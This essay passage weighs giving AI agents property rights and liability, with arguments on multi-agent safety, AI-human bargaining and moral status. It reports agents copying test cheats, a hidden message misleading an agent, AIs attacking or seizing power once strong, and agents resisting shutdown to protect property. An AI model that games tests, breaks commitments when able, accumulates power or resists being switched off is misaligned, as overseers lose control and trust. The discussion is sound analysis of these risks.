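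The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Still, an owner who wants an agent to follow rules might gain more by switching models than by giving the current one property to lose.

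Assigning clear responsibilities within a team can make AI agents behave more safely without giving any of them rights. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, investigates why teams of AI agents can behave less safely than the same model working alone. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, with each agent keeping to its own part of the job and none dealing with risks to the whole. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have a coordinating agent write down the safety requirements for the whole system.

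The packaging firm could do this today. If 18 copies of its agent were comparing suppliers, the firm could make one copy responsible for the group's total commitments and let that copy stop any order. According to *Aligning AI Teams*, the group would then behave roughly as a single agent would. This wouldn't help if a single agent would also have signed the $24,000 contract.

### Unstable goals

Critics can object that an AI agent has no lasting goals that a fine could frustrate. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent only has to behave as though it has goals, and that an A-corp whose AIs kept changing direction would fail.

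The reply deals well with the objection about treating software as human, but less well with an agent whose behaviour changes with a sentence in its instructions. An agent can respond only to the consequences it expects, and other people can influence what it expects. If a hidden message led the agent to believe it could cancel the annual contract for free, liability might have no effect, even if the agent cared a great deal about the A-corp's money.

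Some agents would also manage property badly. Salib and Goldstein compare this with children's contracts, which most US states let the child cancel. They cite a report of a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order. They would wait to grant AIs these rights until AIs can use them to their own benefit. The agent Claudius, which gave away nearly all its stock to journalists, was not ready by that standard.

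### Keeping a promise until it no longer pays

An AI might also keep its contracts only until it is strong enough to ignore them. Salib and Goldstein accept that an all-powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate, but argue that an AI could become very powerful and still have reason to. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Fighting would leave each side with 40% on average, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40%.

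A strong AI might prefer trade to war and still leave humans with a bad deal. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning the same war, it could expect 72% of the resources and humans 8%. Both sides could still gain from a deal, but the AI would accept only one that gave it more than 72%, leaving humans less than 28%.

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by buying a service from someone who is worse at it than you are. Suppose an AI can do research worth $1,000 an hour, so spending half an hour repairing a server costs it $500 of research. If a person can do the repair in four hours for $100, the AI gains by hiring that person, even though it works eight times as fast. The gain disappears if the AI can cheaply run another copy to do the repair, or if it needs the energy or land that humans need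 to live.

Arbel and colleagues add that other A-corps would have a reason to help defend a legal system that protected their own property. Their defence might stop a single dishonest A-corp, but it would help less if most A-corps ran on the same model and changed their behaviour at the same time.

### Property as a source of power

Property could also help an AI become dangerous by letting it buy more computing power, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would increase the danger only if an AI was already a serious threat and could use its wealth to become so strong that it no longer feared humans or needed to trade with them.

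They would reduce that risk by attaching duties to the rights. An AI might lose its property if it improved its own abilities without human oversight or invested in weapons or political influence. It might have to keep records of how it used its computing power. The penalty would depend on how much a violation had helped the AI gain power, since the violation might not have harmed anyone yet. They would also refuse AIs a right to privacy, because humans would need to know how capable the AIs were becoming.

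Salib and Goldstein's conclusion that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it depends heavily on the first table. In that model, a sufficiently capable AI without rights is almost certain to attack, so rights can hardly make an attack more likely. If developers could build capable AIs that accepted being switched off, giving those AIs property might create a conflict of interest. Salib and Goldstein agree that banning dangerous AIs until they can be made safe might be wise, but doubt that governments could do it.

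They also think governments could withdraw the rights after a failed attack, because people would unite against the AIs responsible. If AIs accumulated wealth slowly, people might never unite against them in this way. Arbel and colleagues respond that people would still have the vote, and could tax A-corps, limit their size or keep them out of critical industries. That is a reasonable answer if voters act before A-corps have much political influence, which is another reason to prohibit A-corps from buying influence.

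None of this is urgent for the packaging agent, PA-7. Salib and Goldstein consider current AI systems weak enough for humans to control, and expect that giving such systems rights would do little to change the risk of catastrophe. Giving PA-7 its own property would have to be justified by more ordinary benefits, such as fewer broken contracts, but the firm that owns PA-7 can already be sued over broken contracts.

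### Rights for the AI's own sake

The argument for rights so far has been practical and does not depend on whether AIs have feelings. A separate argument is that AIs may have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether moral status requires the ability to feel pleasure and pain or only some kind of conscious experience, and scientists have no agreed test for either in a machine. Salib and Goldstein prefer to base rights on behaviour because people can observe it. They also doubt that humans would make large sacrifices for AIs, given how people treat farm animals.

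Arguments based on human safety and arguments based on an AI's moral status can support different rights. If an AI could suffer, a right not to be mistreated would matter even if it did nothing for human safety. Safety might require limits on copying and privacy that an AI with moral status could have reason to resent. Governments could also withdraw a right more easily if its only purpose was to protect humans.

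AI companies disagree about moral status too. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In October 2026 it announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards them, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models will be very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

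Suleyman's warning might also apply to property. Liability can deter an AI agent only if the agent tries to protect its property, and such an agent may also resist an owner who wants to close its account or switch it off.
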